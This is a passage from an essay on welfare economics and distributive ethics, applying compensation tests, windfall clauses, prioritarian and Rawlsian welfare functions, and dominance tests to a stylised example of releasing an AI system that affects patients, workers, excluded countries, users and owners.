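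The arithmetic is correct. If the company kept staged access and the owners actually paid $10,000, they could compensate the ill, the excluded and the users for everything they had missed and still have money left. Without that payment, the owners' interests prevail simply because owners can offer more. Hicks made a related complaint that Alfred Marshall and Arthur Pigou added up monetary gains without considering that money matters less to the rich.

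### Defences of a payment that nobody makes

In 1950, the economist Ian Little made the standard objection to compensation tests. He considered a change that makes the poor poorer and the rich so much richer that they could more than compensate the poor, but won't. He thought few people in England would say that such a change had necessarily made the community wealthier.

Hicks answered in 1941 that losses even out in the long run. A society that always follows the test will make many decisions, and someone who loses from one will gain from others. Suppose a worker faces 20 decisions, and from each she is equally likely to gain 3 points or lose 2. On average she ends up 10 points ahead, with about a 13% chance of ending up behind. Over 100 decisions, that chance drops to about 2%.

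These figures assume that her luck in one decision is independent of her luck in the next. Little replied that losers have no guarantee that later decisions will favour them, and Hicks's argument looks weak for AI. A translator who loses work to one model will probably lose more to its successor, because both do the same job. If she loses every time, she will be down 40 points after 20 decisions.

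Kaldor and Scitovsky also defended the tests more modestly, as a way to find out what is economically possible. Politicians would then decide, on their own values, which change to make and whether to compensate anyone. This defence seems right to me only for the tests' arithmetic, which a critic can accept. The comparison of 82 with 22 shows that some version of open release would harm nobody, but it gives no reason to choose the version that harms the workers.

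A more ambitious defence relies on the tax system to help the losers. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax*, argue that legal rules should aim at efficiency and that redistribution should be left to taxes and transfers. Suppose high earners pay 30% income tax, and an inefficient legal rule takes another 1% of their income for the poor. They keep 69 cents of each extra dollar. If an efficient rule replaces the inefficient one and the tax rises to 31%, they still keep 69 cents, so they work as much as before. The poor receive the same amount, and the government can also share out what the inefficient rule wasted.

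In Kaplow and Shavell's longer example, accidents cost each person $1,000 under an efficient liability rule. A redistributive rule would save the poorest people $500 and cost those earning $100,000 an extra $1,000. If incomes are spread evenly between zero and $100,000, the redistributive rule wastes an average of $250 per person. Kaplow and Shavell construct an income tax that, combined with the efficient rule, leaves everyone exactly as well off as the redistributive rule would and collects an average of $250 more per person.

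Their reasoning counts against the levy when applied to the five groups. If the company released the system openly and the government then moved 14 points from the owners to the workers and 8 to the excluded, the workers would have 44 and the excluded 36, the same as under the levy. The ill, the users and the owners would all do better than under the levy.

The argument depends on the later tax, without which the workers stay at 30. Kaplow and Shavell mention the objection that politics may keep redistribution too low. They answer that courts could hardly redistribute much without legislators noticing, and they don't address what the proper role of courts is. An AI company is in a different position from a court, but it can't pass a tax either. No single government both taxes the owners and supports the excluded, because the excluded live in other countries.

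The tax argument also concerns the overall distribution of income, and Kaplow and Shavell set aside payments that people deserve for some other reason. An income tax treats a translator whose income has fallen to $30,000 exactly like someone who has always earned $30,000, while compensation is meant to treat them differently. In *Why The Legal System Is Not Necessarily Less Efficient*, Usher thinks the efficiency-only doctrine applies in some cases, but far fewer than its advocates suppose.

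Neither taxes nor luck in later decisions can compensate someone who has died. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons who developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations to protect their business. However rich the secret made them, they could not have compensated the women and children who died in births where forceps would have helped.

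Kaldor's and Hicks's tests can also disagree about a rule that would cause someone's death. Suppose strict limits on a model's biology functions would make everyone else a little safer but leave one known patient without a drug she needs to survive. No sum would make up for her death, so the limits fail Kaldor's test. They pass Hicks's test unless she can raise enough money to pay everyone else to give them up, so the result of that test depends on her wealth. When death is still only a risk, others can compensate people for bearing it, as Bostrom and colleagues propose.

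### Open release with transfers

The simplest answer to Little is to pay the compensation. Suppose the company releases the system openly on condition that the owners give 20 points to the workers and 2 to the excluded.

| Deployment rule | Ill | Workers | Excluded | Users | Owners |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hold | 20 | 50 | 30 | 60 | 80 |
| Staged access | 31 | 50 | 27 | 62 | 100 |
| Open release with transfers | 40 | 50 | 30 | 70 | 110 |

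Nobody is worse off than under Hold, and three groups are much better off. The new rule also Pareto-dominates staged access. It still fails the benefit-to-all standard because the workers and the excluded only break even, but one more point for each would meet it. The new rule doesn't dominate the levy, under which the excluded reach 36. To match that, the owners would have to give the excluded another 6 points, which would leave the owners with 104.

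Real transfers lose some of their value, for example to administration and fraud, or because taxes discourage work. The owners gain 52 from open release and the losers need 22, so the owners can compensate them alone if at least 42% of what they give arrives. If the owners also insist on doing as well as under staged access, they can spend only 32, and about 69% has to arrive. The ill and the users could contribute too, which would lower the minimum to 27%, but then sick people would be paying for the workers' losses and the owners would still give up their whole gain.

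These percentages measure welfare. A dollar often does more for a worker than for an owner, so the share of welfare that reaches workers could be high even when much of the money is lost in the transfer. But a cheque may replace a worker's wage and still leave them without a job. *Steering Technological Progress*, a set of slides by Korinek and Stiglitz (2022), allows for the possibility that paid work directly gives people something besides income.

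Hicks himself wanted economists to consider each reform together with some measure of compensation. He wrote that economic progress had left behind "a roll of victims" that was enough to give good policy a bad name. He also wanted economists to count the production that would be lost by compensating people, and expected this to rule out many reforms with small gains.

Yet he didn't think losers always deserve payment. In a footnote he discusses the "hard-boiled" view that people should have allowed for the risk, and says this view is probably decisive for ordinary improvements in productivity, such as inventions. If so, the workers in the example would get nothing. I doubt many translators would agree, and their objection has some merit.

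Someone who trained for a job in 2010 could hardly have foreseen an AI system that does most of it. Releasing such a system is a decision a company makes on a particular day, with a fair idea of who will lose by it.

### Who can pay, and when

The example assumes that the owners have the money when the workers need it. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, model where the money would come from. In their model, AI competes with "substitutable" workers, such as translators and customer-service staff. "Complementary" workers, such as machine-learning engineers, build the AI. Everyone else, including doctors and teachers, works alongside AI, and their wages rise in line with total output.

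While firms employ both AI and substitutable workers, those workers can earn no more than the AI that does the same job costs. With competition, the price of AI equals the wages that go into making it. It follows that

w_C / w_S = (ΦA)^(1/α)

where w_C and w_S are the wages of complementary and substitutable workers, A is the productivity of AI production, α is the complementary workers' share of its cost, and Φ is a constant that depends on α. If α is one half, doubling A quadruples the ratio. The number of workers of each type makes no difference.

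Jackson and Kanik compare two aims for a tax on complementary workers. Keeping substitutable workers at their old level of consumption requires a tax rate that first rises and later falls, because the complementary workers eventually earn so much that a smaller fraction of their pay is enough. Giving all workers the same proportional gain requires a rate that keeps rising. A government that promises to make up losses and one that promises equal proportional gains would therefore start with similar policies and end up with very different ones.

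When a single company controls AI, it charges more and adoption slows. Fewer workers lose out, but there is also less to share. Early on, the company's profits grow more slowly than the workers' losses, so a profit tax can't cover the compensation, and the engineers have to pay as well. Later, profits alone are enough. So the owners in the example might not be able to pay in full until some years after the first workers lost their income. The real shortfall could be larger, because Jackson and Kanik assume that people work just as much however heavily the government taxes their wages.

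AI developers have shown some willingness to pay. Jackson and Kanik quote Dario Amodei as expecting taxes on "people like me" and perhaps on AI companies specifically, and OpenAI as favouring more reliance on taxes on capital. Such taxes require legislation, but a company can bind itself to pay without it.

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies promise to donate part of any enormous profits they make, and that they sign this promise before any of them has a serious prospect of such profits. How much a company owes depends on its profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

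| Profits as a share of world product | Share of the profits in this band that the company donates |
|---|---:|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In one example, a company makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, about $24 billion on the next band and $464 billion on the rest. The total of $488 billion is just under 10% of its profit.

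Signing early matters because, as HET Website notes, winners are unlikely to surrender their gains once they have them. It also makes the promise cheaper. For a company with a 1% chance of such profits, O'Keefe and colleagues put the present cost at about $649 million, some 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. They argue that the clause is therefore lawful in the United States, where courts give directors wide discretion over donations and judge a decision by what was known when they made it. By the same calculation, a company with a 20% chance would be promising about $13 billion, so it becomes harder to get companies to sign as a windfall gets closer.

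Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, are more optimistic that companies would sign. In their model of competing developers, companies benefit from joining in a wide range of scenarios, join more often when the competition is more dangerous, and rarely want to leave after learning how capable their rivals are. The result is theoretical, and no model can show that a board would keep a promise worth hundreds of billions of dollars. O'Keefe and colleagues themselves worry about loopholes and creative accounting.

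The clause is a poor way to compensate people for a particular release. With a world product of $100 trillion, a company would owe nothing on its first $100 billion of profits and only $9 billion on the next $900 billion. The translators would have lost their work long before the company owed anything. The money is also for humanity broadly, with special attention to the harm AI does, so no individual worker has a claim to it. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall, but they defend the clause as something companies can adopt now and as a way to move money across borders.

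### Sharing across borders

Borders matter most to people excluded from compensation. *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) warns that AI could reverse the gains developing countries have made from joining the world economy, because it tends to save labour and favour countries that are already ahead.

Proposals to counter this are usually called benefit sharing. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, distinguish between sharing the resources needed to build AI, access to finished systems, and the financial proceeds. In the example, access wouldn't compensate the excluded, because they already have it under open release and what they lose is export work. Computing power and training might help them build their own industry, but slowly, and with the risk of spreading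 dangerous capabilities. Money could make up the 2 points directly and would let the recipients decide how to spend it, but it is hard to persuade companies and governments to give it.

Clare and colleagues add that some sharing may be unnecessary if markets spread AI anyway. They cite falling prices and open models with hundreds of millions of downloads in more than 150 countries. They have a fair point about access, but lower prices don't bring back the lost export work.

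Rich states may share for their own reasons, such as winning allies or getting others to adopt common safety standards. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) presents sharing AI resources as an incentive for states behind the frontier to join a safety treaty. This kind of sharing is closer to a purchase than to compensation, because it goes to the states whose signatures are most valuable. A poor country whose signature nobody needs could lose heavily and receive nothing. Clare and colleagues also warn that recipients can become dependent on the states that supply them.

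Gabriel and Kasirzadeh would ask for more than compensation. They argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, whether or not they helped to create it. Open release with transfers leaves the excluded at 30, where they started, so it repairs the harm but gives them no benefit. One of their arguments rests on human rights, and they concede that it weakens once people's basic needs are met. If 30 means that basic needs are unmet, as it appears to, this argument would still support the excluded more than the users. They leave open how to deliver the benefits, though they note that technology can sometimes help the poor more reliably than aid does, as mobile phones have.

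### Choosing the technology when transfers are costly

If compensation is expensive, it may be better to avoid some of the losses. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) argue that under plausible conditions governments can compensate the losers from AI through taxes that don't distort people's choices. Their later work considers cases where redistribution wastes resources or politics prevents it.

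*Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2026) studies how to guide innovation towards technologies that raise the demand for labour. In the model of an earlier version (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2025), a planner who can redistribute at no cost picks the technology that produces the most and uses transfers to distribute the gains. When transfers are costly, the planner gives up some output for a technology that requires less redistribution. This steering is worth more when the safety net is less efficient.

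The same reasoning applies to deployment rules. Suppose the owners alone must bring every other group back to at least its level under Hold.

| Deployment rule | Losses to make good | Owners' gain over Hold | Share that must arrive |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Staged access | 3 | 20 | 15% |
| Release with levy | 6 | 15 | 40% |
| Open release | 22 | 52 | 42% |

If only a quarter of each payment reaches the people it is meant for, staged access is the only form of release whose losers the owners can fully compensate. Korinek and Stiglitz find, however, that steering technology in this way has limits. As technology makes labour less valuable, steering first becomes more worthwhile, but beyond a certain point it achieves less and less, and policy should shift towards redistribution. For example, delaying a release does little to protect translators' wages if hardly anyone would pay for a translator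 under any rule.

Between these extremes, the owners and the ill can prefer different rules. Suppose both rules promise full compensation but only half of each payment arrives. The owners then end at 94 under staged access and 88 under open release, so they would prefer staged access. The ill would get 31 under staged access instead of 40 under open release.

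## Adding up welfare, with or without priority to the worse off

When the losers aren't fully compensated, someone has to decide whether other people's gains justify their losses. A social welfare function is a formula for making this decision. It combines everyone's welfare levels into a single number, and the option with the highest number is best. Wei (2026), in *Measure of Morality*, calls such a function welfarist if the number depends only on people's welfare.

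The general idea comes from the economist Abram Bergson. Critics from Pareto's school had discredited the older notion of social welfare as a sum of measurable utilities, as John Harsanyi recounts in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Bergson replaced the sum with a function that could take any form, which each person would choose according to their ethical or political values.

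Scoring every option with the same formula prevents a common inconsistency. Wei compares three ways of dividing welfare between two people: 5 and 9, 6 and 6, or 6 and 7. Someone who likes equality may prefer 6 and 6 to 5 and 9, and will also prefer 6 and 7 to 6 and 6, because one person gains and nobody loses. But since neither 6 and 7 nor 5 and 9 is equal, the same person may then choose 5 and 9 over 6 and 7 for its larger total, which makes the preferences circular. A function that gives each option one number prevents this, but its user must decide how much total welfare to give up for a better distribution.

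### The plain sum, Atkinson's formula and leximin

Utilitarians use the plain sum:

W = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

A point of welfare counts the same whoever gets it. Prioritarians apply a function f to each person's level before they add:

W = f(w₁) + f(w₂) + … + f(wₙ)

The function f always rises, so a gain to anyone is an improvement. But it rises more and more slowly, so a point adds less to the total the better off its recipient already is. The usual choice of f comes from the British economist Anthony Atkinson, who devised it for incomes:

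f(w) = w^(1−g)/(1−g), or the natural logarithm of w when g = 1

The number g sets the strength of the priority. A very small gain to someone at level w counts in proportion to w^(−g), so it counts 2^g times as much as the same gain to someone twice as well off. At g = 0 there is no priority and the formula reduces to the plain sum. At g = 0.5 the gain to the worse-off person counts about 1.4 times as much, at g = 1 twice as much, and at g = 2 four times as much.

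Maximin ranks options only by the welfare of the worst-off person. Leximin, which Shenoy and Martin set out with references to John Rawls's work, adds a way to break ties. If two options give the worst off the same welfare, leximin picks the one that gives the second worst off more, and so on up to the best off. Atkinson's formula approaches leximin as g grows without limit.

| Deployment rule | Plain sum | Sum of square roots (g = 0.5) | Sum of logarithms (g = 1) | Worst-off group |
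|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hold | 240 | 33.71 | 18.79 | 20 |
| Staged access | 270 | 35.71 | 19.37 | 27 |
| Release with levy | 275 | 36.34 | 19.64 | 34 |
| Open release | 300 | 36.95 | 19.55 | 28 |

(Strictly, the formula at g = 0.5 gives twice the sum of the square roots, which makes no difference to the ranking.)

Open release ranks first on the plain sum and with square roots, and the levy ranks first with logarithms and under maximin. The lead changes near g = 0.83, where a small gain to someone at 20 (the level of the ill under Hold) counts about three times as much as the same gain to someone at 80 (the level of the owners). At higher ratios, this formula ranks the levy first.

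Moving from the levy to open release gives the owners 37 points, the ill 6 and the users 4, while the workers lose 14 and the excluded 8. The plain sum rises by 25. A sum of logarithms depends instead on the proportion by which each group's level changes. In that sum, the owners' gain adds 0.33 and the workers' loss subtracts 0.38, so the workers' loss of 14 points outweighs the owners' gain of 37.

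The logarithms are easier to interpret when converted into the level of welfare that would be equally good if everyone had it. Average welfare under open release is 60, but with logarithms that outcome is as good as everyone having 49.9. The levy has a lower average, 55, but is as good as everyone having 50.8. Inequality therefore lowers the value of open release by about 10 points per person and the value of the levy by about 4.

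Raising g can reverse the ranking more than once. Staged access ranks below open release at g = 1, above it between about 1.8 and 6.2, and below it again at higher values. The two lowest groups fare almost the same under both rules, with 27 and 31 under staged access and 28 and 30 under open release. The next group up has 50 under staged access and 40 under open release. Moderate priority gives that gap of 10 enough weight to put staged access ahead. Under extreme priority, open release is ahead because the lowest group has 28 rather than 27.

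### Two reasons to favour the poor

A dollar usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one. An improvement of the same size may also matter more if the person who gets it is worse off. These claims often support the same policy, but Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, distinguishes them. Utilitarians accept the first, which is a generalisation about the world and has exceptions. For instance, some disabled people benefit less from extra money than healthy people do, and a utilitarian would then give the money to the healthy. The second claim, which Parfit expresses by saying that utility has "diminishing marginal moral importance", is a moral one and has no such exceptions.

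In the compensation tests, one point of welfare is assumed to be worth $5,000 to an owner and $500 to an excluded person. A payment of $50 therefore adds a hundredth of a point to the owner's welfare or a tenth of a point to the excluded person's, so a utilitarian values it ten times as much when it goes to the excluded person. Under the levy, the owner's welfare is 95 and the excluded person's is 36. A prioritarian who uses logarithms multiplies the utilitarian's ratio by 95/36, and so values the payment about 26 times as much when it goes to the excluded person.

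Confusing the two reasons leads to double counting. The numbers in the example are levels of welfare, so they already reflect how much a dollar does for each group. The distributional weights in official guidance apply to money, so applying them to these numbers would count that effect twice.

### Harsanyi's argument for the plain sum

Mill and Sidgwick argued for utilitarianism but took the adding-up for granted, according to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. Harsanyi supplied the missing argument in the 1950s. His Aggregation Theorem, as Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, presents it, concerns prospects, which are outcomes with probabilities attached. For an equally weighted sum, the argument needs four premises:

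- For each person, the ranking of prospects from worse to better obeys expected utility theory, so a prospect is as good as the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
- The overall ranking, which takes everyone into account, obeys expected utility theory too.
- If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.
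- It makes no difference overall if two people swap places.

The proof is short. By the Pareto premise, two prospects that are equally good for each person are equally good overall, so overall value V depends only on people's expected utilities. Take a lottery that yields outcome x with probability p and outcome y otherwise. Person i's expected utility is puᵢ(x) + (1 − p)uᵢ(y), and the overall value is pV(x) + (1 − p)V(y). V therefore turns any mixture of utilities into the same mixture of values. Apart from a constant that doesn't affect the ranking, only a weighted sum does this:

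V = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

The Pareto premise makes every weight positive. If people's utilities share a common unit, the swapping premise makes the weights equal.

Critics have still questioned the premises, including the one that the overall ranking obeys expected utility theory. Suppose two patients are equally suited to the only place in a drug trial, and giving it to either would be equally good. The premise then implies that tossing a coin for the place is exactly as good as giving it directly to one of them. Many people think the coin toss is better because it gives both a fair chance. Greaves lists a 1967 paper by the economist Peter Diamond among the works that question this premise.

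The Pareto premise can also give weight to mistaken beliefs. Workers might back a release because they expect it to bring them promotions, while owners back it because they expect it to let them dismiss the workers. Everyone approves, but at least one group is wrong. Greaves reports an argument by Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that we should defer to people about their own tastes but not about facts. This objection does not apply where people agree on the probabilities.

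Swapping is the least troublesome as a moral idea, but the ranking of each person's prospects doesn't determine whether a unit of one person's utility equals a unit of another's. Greaves accepts that, without further assumptions, Harsanyi establishes at most a weighted sum of people's utilities.

The best-known criticism, made by Amartya Sen and John Weymark, is that Harsanyi's utilities may not measure welfare. They are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which come from choices between gambles. If keeping her present job is exactly as good for a worker as an even chance of promotion or dismissal, then her present job lies halfway between the two on this scale. But promotion might still improve her life by less than dismissal would damage it. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) note that Sen thought the theorems hardly relevant to social ethics.

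Suppose someone's preferences over gambles give three outcomes the values 25, 36 and 49. The step from 36 to 49 is larger than the step from 25 to 36. The square roots of these values, 5, 6 and 7, put the outcomes in the same order but with equal steps. A utilitarian who takes the square roots to be welfare and adds them up will rank all outcomes that involve no risk in the same way as a prioritarian who takes the original values to be welfare and uses g = 0.5.

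Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that, before decision theory, words such as "well-being" didn't refer to one precise quantity, so he was entitled to choose among several scales. She calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup". Sen, by contrast, thinks people can judge the size of gains by introspection. If Greaves is right, a value of g means nothing until its user specifies what makes two gains equally large. This question is easy to forget here because the example stipulates equal units.

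### Parfit's argument for priority

Parfit begins with a case from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. A parent has one healthy child and one with a painful disability. Moving to the suburbs would help the healthy child a lot, and moving to the city would help the disabled child somewhat less. Nagel thinks the disabled child's gain is more urgent even though it is smaller. Parfit builds a more general view from this judgement:

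- A smaller benefit to someone worse off can matter more than a larger benefit to someone better off.
- It would matter just as much if the better-off person didn't exist.
- Inequality that is bad for nobody isn't bad at all.
- So benefits matter more the lower the recipient's absolute level of welfare.

A utilitarian can answer that our intuitions about the two children are unreliable. In everyday life, helping a worse-off person usually does more good, and it takes effort to imagine a case in which it does less. Parfit guards against this by stipulating that a rise from 9 to 10 is as large a benefit as a rise from 99 to 100, but readers may not manage to keep to the stipulation.

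The claim about absolute levels separates prioritarians from egalitarians. Parfit compares worse-off people to people at high altitude, who find it hard to breathe whether or not anybody lives lower down. In the example, a point for an ill person at 20 matters just as much to a prioritarian whether the owners have 80 or 800. Many people disagree, because they think poverty is worse alongside great wealth. Parfit can partly agree, because wealthy neighbours may gain power over poor people or damage their self-respect, and these effects already lower the poor people's welfare.

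Parfit develops the point about harmless inequality in his Levelling Down Objection. Suppose the company has released the system openly, and the owners then fall from 132 points to 80 in an accident that benefits nobody. The gap between the best-off and worst-off groups shrinks from 104 to 52. If inequality is bad in itself, the accident was good in one respect. Parfit finds this hard to believe, and on the priority view the accident was only a loss.

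Many egalitarians reply that equality is only one of several values, and that the owners' loss makes the accident bad overall. Parfit (2012) answers that a theory must be right about both the overall verdict and which facts make an outcome better or worse. Larry Temkin accepts the implication, and Parfit quotes him as saying that a world where everybody is blind is in one respect better than one where only some people are, although he would never blind anyone. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin argues that egalitarians can resist the objection. People who share his view that unfairness can be bad without being bad for anyone have little reason to give up equality for priority.

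Even those who accept the argument cannot derive a value of g from it. Parfit says that prioritarians must use their judgement to decide how large a benefit to the better off outweighs a smaller one to the worse off. Cases like Nagel's can help. In Parfit's figures for that case, the healthy child is at 20 and the disabled child at 10 in one outcome, and they are at 25 and 9 in the other. With Atkinson's formula, a parent who chooses the first outcome needs a g above about 1.9. A parent who applied the same g to the release of the AI system would rank the levy well above open release. But parents have special duties to their children, and many would hesitate to treat strangers in the same way.

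Giving priority to the worse off also has an awkward consequence when only one person is affected. Suppose a patient can stay at a welfare level of 50 or take a gamble with equal chances of 90 and 20. The gamble gives her an average of 55, so in Harsanyi's terms it is better for her. A prioritarian who averages the logarithms would value the gamble the same as a certain 42 and would want to stop her from taking it, although nobody else could lose. This conflicts with Harsanyi's Pareto premise, so prioritarians have to reject either that premise or this way of applying their formula to risk.

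Parfit's lecture also assumes that nobody deserves to be better off than anyone else or has a special claim to anything. He mentions the philosopher Robert Nozick's objection that we can't judge a distribution without knowing how people came by what they have. The owners might say that they paid for the system and took the risk of failure, while a worker might say that the company trained it on her work. Neither claim affects a welfarist function, which uses only the numbers in the table. Bostrom's prioritarian case for deploying superintelligence earlier compares welfare levels in the same way.

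### Rawls, the worst off and Harsanyi's reply

Rawls gave the worst off a much stronger claim. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he asked which principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own talents, wealth or position. One part of his argument runs as follows:

- Principles are fair if people would agree to them without knowing who they will turn out to be.
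- Behind the veil, people have no basis for estimating how likely they are to end up in any particular position.
- They care far more about avoiding an intolerable life than about what they might gain above a secure minimum.
- So they would choose principles that make the worst position as good as possible.

Harsanyi too had earlier imagined an observer who doesn't know which member of society he will be, but he gave the observer an equal chance of being each one, to represent impartiality. The observer then maximises expected welfare. In the example, expected welfare is 60 under open release, 55 under the levy, 54 under staged access and 48 under Hold, so the observer ranks the rules in the same order as the plain sum does.

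Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, argued that maximin leads to absurd decisions and that nobody could live by it. In his best-known example, a New Yorker has to choose between a dull, badly paid job at home and a good one in Chicago. The plane to Chicago might crash, so under maximin he must stay, however small the chance of a crash.

Rawls thought maximin reasonable only in special conditions, such as those behind the veil, where a whole life is at stake and the probabilities are unknown. The dispute therefore depends heavily on the claim about an intolerable life. If a welfare level of 28 means hunger and early death, a cautious person would give up a great deal to get 34 instead. If it means a modest but decent life, it is hard to see why anyone would refuse a one-in-five chance of 132 to avoid it. Nobody can tell which is true from the numbers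 in the example, or from most forecasts about AI.

In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), Rawls also insisted that maximin as a standard of fairness is very different from maximin as a rule for uncertain choices, and he gave reasons for the first that don't depend on the second. One of his wider themes is that nobody deserves their natural talents, so the talented have no special claim to the rewards these bring. Parfit replies that this only "clears the decks" by removing an objection to redistribution. Utilitarians also think the talented have no such claim, but they would redistribute to make the sum of welfare as large as possible, so a further argument is needed to explain why the worst off should come first.

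Harsanyi's charge of absurdity also applies to maximin as a standard of fairness. Maximin ranks open release above staged access because the excluded have 28 under open release and 27 under staged access, even though the workers fall from 50 to 30. If open release left the excluded at 26, the order would reverse, even if the ill recovered completely. Leximin doesn't help, because it considers the other groups only when the worst off are tied. Defenders can reply that real policies rarely help the worst off by one point while doing enormous harm to everyone just above them. But the example contains almost exactly such a case, and its deployment rules are not bizarre.

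Rawls might object to this use of his theory. He applied it to the basic institutions of a society and measured people's positions by goods such as income and opportunity, not by welfare. A single company's AI release is a smaller matter, but a release that could change the position of every worker in an economy seems closer to his subject.

*Rawls versus utilitarianism in the light of political liberalism* describes the debate as ending in a standoff. The argument for maximin isn't compelling, but Rawls's challenge shows that the plain sum is only one of many functions that morality might require us to maximise. Atkinson's formula covers a range of these functions, and most of the plausible disagreement is about values of g between the extremes of the plain sum and maximin.

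### Comparing welfare between people

All of these functions compare different people's welfare, but they don't all need the same comparisons. The plain sum needs a common unit but not comparable levels. Under the plain sum, the levy overtakes open release once a point on the owners' scale is worth less than about a third of a point on anyone else's.

Maximin requires comparable welfare levels but doesn't use the size of the differences between them. Suppose the excluded are 5 points better off than the table indicates, perhaps because outsiders underrate life in their countries. The worst-off group would then have 31 under staged access and 30 under open release, so those two rules would swap places in the ranking, while the levy would still come first.

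Atkinson's formula needs a meaningful zero point as well as comparable units and levels. Adding 20 to every number in the original table leaves every gain, loss and gap the same, but with logarithms open release now beats the levy by 21.40 to 21.37. This happens because logarithms depend on proportional changes, so a gain from 20 to 40 counts for more than one from 40 to 60. An analyst who uses the formula therefore has to say what a life at zero is like. It could be a life barely worth living or one without any good experiences, and these need not be the same.

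Some economists think welfare can in principle be compared between people. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, defends such comparisons on grounds of common sense and practice, and draws on Francis Edgeworth's idea of a just perceivable increment of happiness. One could count the smallest improvements each person can notice and treat them all as equal. Oddly, if two people are equally happy but one notices finer differences, this method gives that person's happiness more weight because it contains more noticeable steps. The method also seems better suited to comparing pleasures in a laboratory than to comparing a translator's lost career with a patient's recovery.

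### Can evidence settle g?

Researchers can ask people how much inequality they would accept. Suppose a survey describes one person with an income of $20,000 and another with $80,000, and respondents say they would take $100 from the richer person as long as at least $25 reached the poorer one. These respondents value a dollar for the poorer person four times as much as a dollar for the richer one.

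That answer is compatible with very different values of g. If welfare rises with the logarithm of income, a dollar adds four times as much welfare for the person with a quarter of the income, so the respondents are utilitarians, with g = 0. If welfare instead rises with the square root of income, a dollar adds only twice as much for the poorer person, who has half the welfare of the richer one. The remaining factor of two then comes from priority, with g = 1. The levy ranks higher if g = 1 and open release if g = 0, so we can't use a survey about money to choose between them without separate evidence on how income affects welfare.

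Questions about years of healthy life avoid some of this difficulty because healthy years are a closer measure of welfare. But people may still assume that an extra year benefits someone more if they have had few. And when survey respondents choose for a society in which they could be anyone, a cautious answer may reflect a dislike of risk rather than a view about fairness.

Behavioural experiments suggest that people care about more than their own consumption. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, cites a review in which Ernst Fehr and Gary Charness found that these preferences vary from person to person and urged economists to take account of them. Manski complains that researchers often assume a social welfare function far from what the population wants. He would rather include people's concern for equity in their individual utilities and then add these up.

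Under Manski's approach, even a plain sum (g = 0) gives inequality some weight if the gap between owners and workers distresses users and the number for the users includes that distress. An analyst who then raised g because surveys show that people dislike inequality would count the same dislike twice. The approach also has to include less attractive preferences because, as Manski notes, some people want to increase certain inequalities.

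Even a good survey measures only what people think is fair, and a majority can be wrong. A democratic government still has a reason to follow its citizens' views, because it acts in their name. That reason is weaker for a company whose release affects people in countries where nobody was surveyed.

Evidence can still show that a disagreement about g does not affect a particular choice. Suppose people were asked careful questions about welfare, not money, and their answers all implied a g between 1 and 3. A gain to someone at 20 counts four times as much as the same gain to someone at 80 if g is 1, and 64 times as much if g is 3. The respondents would disagree widely about how much priority to give the worse off, but they would all rank the levy above open release.

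## Rankings that need no exact weights

People who disagree about g can still agree on a ranking. Economists have extended this idea beyond a single formula with dominance tests, which check whether every welfare function with certain broad features ranks two options the same way. If so, people who accept those features can rank the options without settling their other disagreements. Otherwise, the test doesn't rank the options.

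### Comparing place by place

The simplest test began as an account of justice between two people. In *Some Formal Models of Grading Principles*, Suppes (1966) has each person rank everything that could happen to either of them. For instance, if a man and his neighbour are equally well off, the man should rank the neighbour getting $1,000 above getting $50 himself. One outcome is more just than another if it is at least as good for both people and better for one of them, either as things stand or after the two people swap places in one of the outcomes.

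Amartya Sen later extended the test to any number of people, and economists call it the Suppes-Sen test. With each option's welfare levels sorted from lowest to highest, w₍ₖ₎(A) is the level in place k under option A. A beats B when w₍ₖ₎(A) ≥ w₍ₖ₎(B) in every place and w₍ₖ₎(A) > w₍ₖ₎(B) in at least one.

| Deployment rule | Lowest | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
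| Hold | 20 | 30 | 50 | 60 | 80 |
| Staged access | 27 | 31 | 50 | 62 | 100 |
| Release with levy | 34 | 36 | 44 | 66 | 95 |
| Open release | 28 | 30 | 40 | 70 | 132 |

Staged access beats Hold because the two tie for the third-lowest group and staged access is ahead for the other four. The other five pairs of rules remain unranked. The levy would also beat Hold if its third-lowest group had 50 instead of 44.

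The test gives only one ranking out of six, but Pareto dominance gives none. The test uses only the order of people's welfare levels, so nobody has to compare the size of one person's gain with another's loss. Anyone who is impartial and prefers more welfare to less has to accept the ranking, even if they like inequality.

Suppes himself thought the structure too weak to support an elaborate theory. He imagines an arbitrator who can easily rank four holidays, with Hawaii first, then Florida, New York and Chicago. The arbitrator may still find it very hard to say whether giving one person Hawaii and the other Chicago is better than giving them New York and Florida. The test ranks neither pair above the other, because Hawaii is better than Florida but Chicago is worse than New York.

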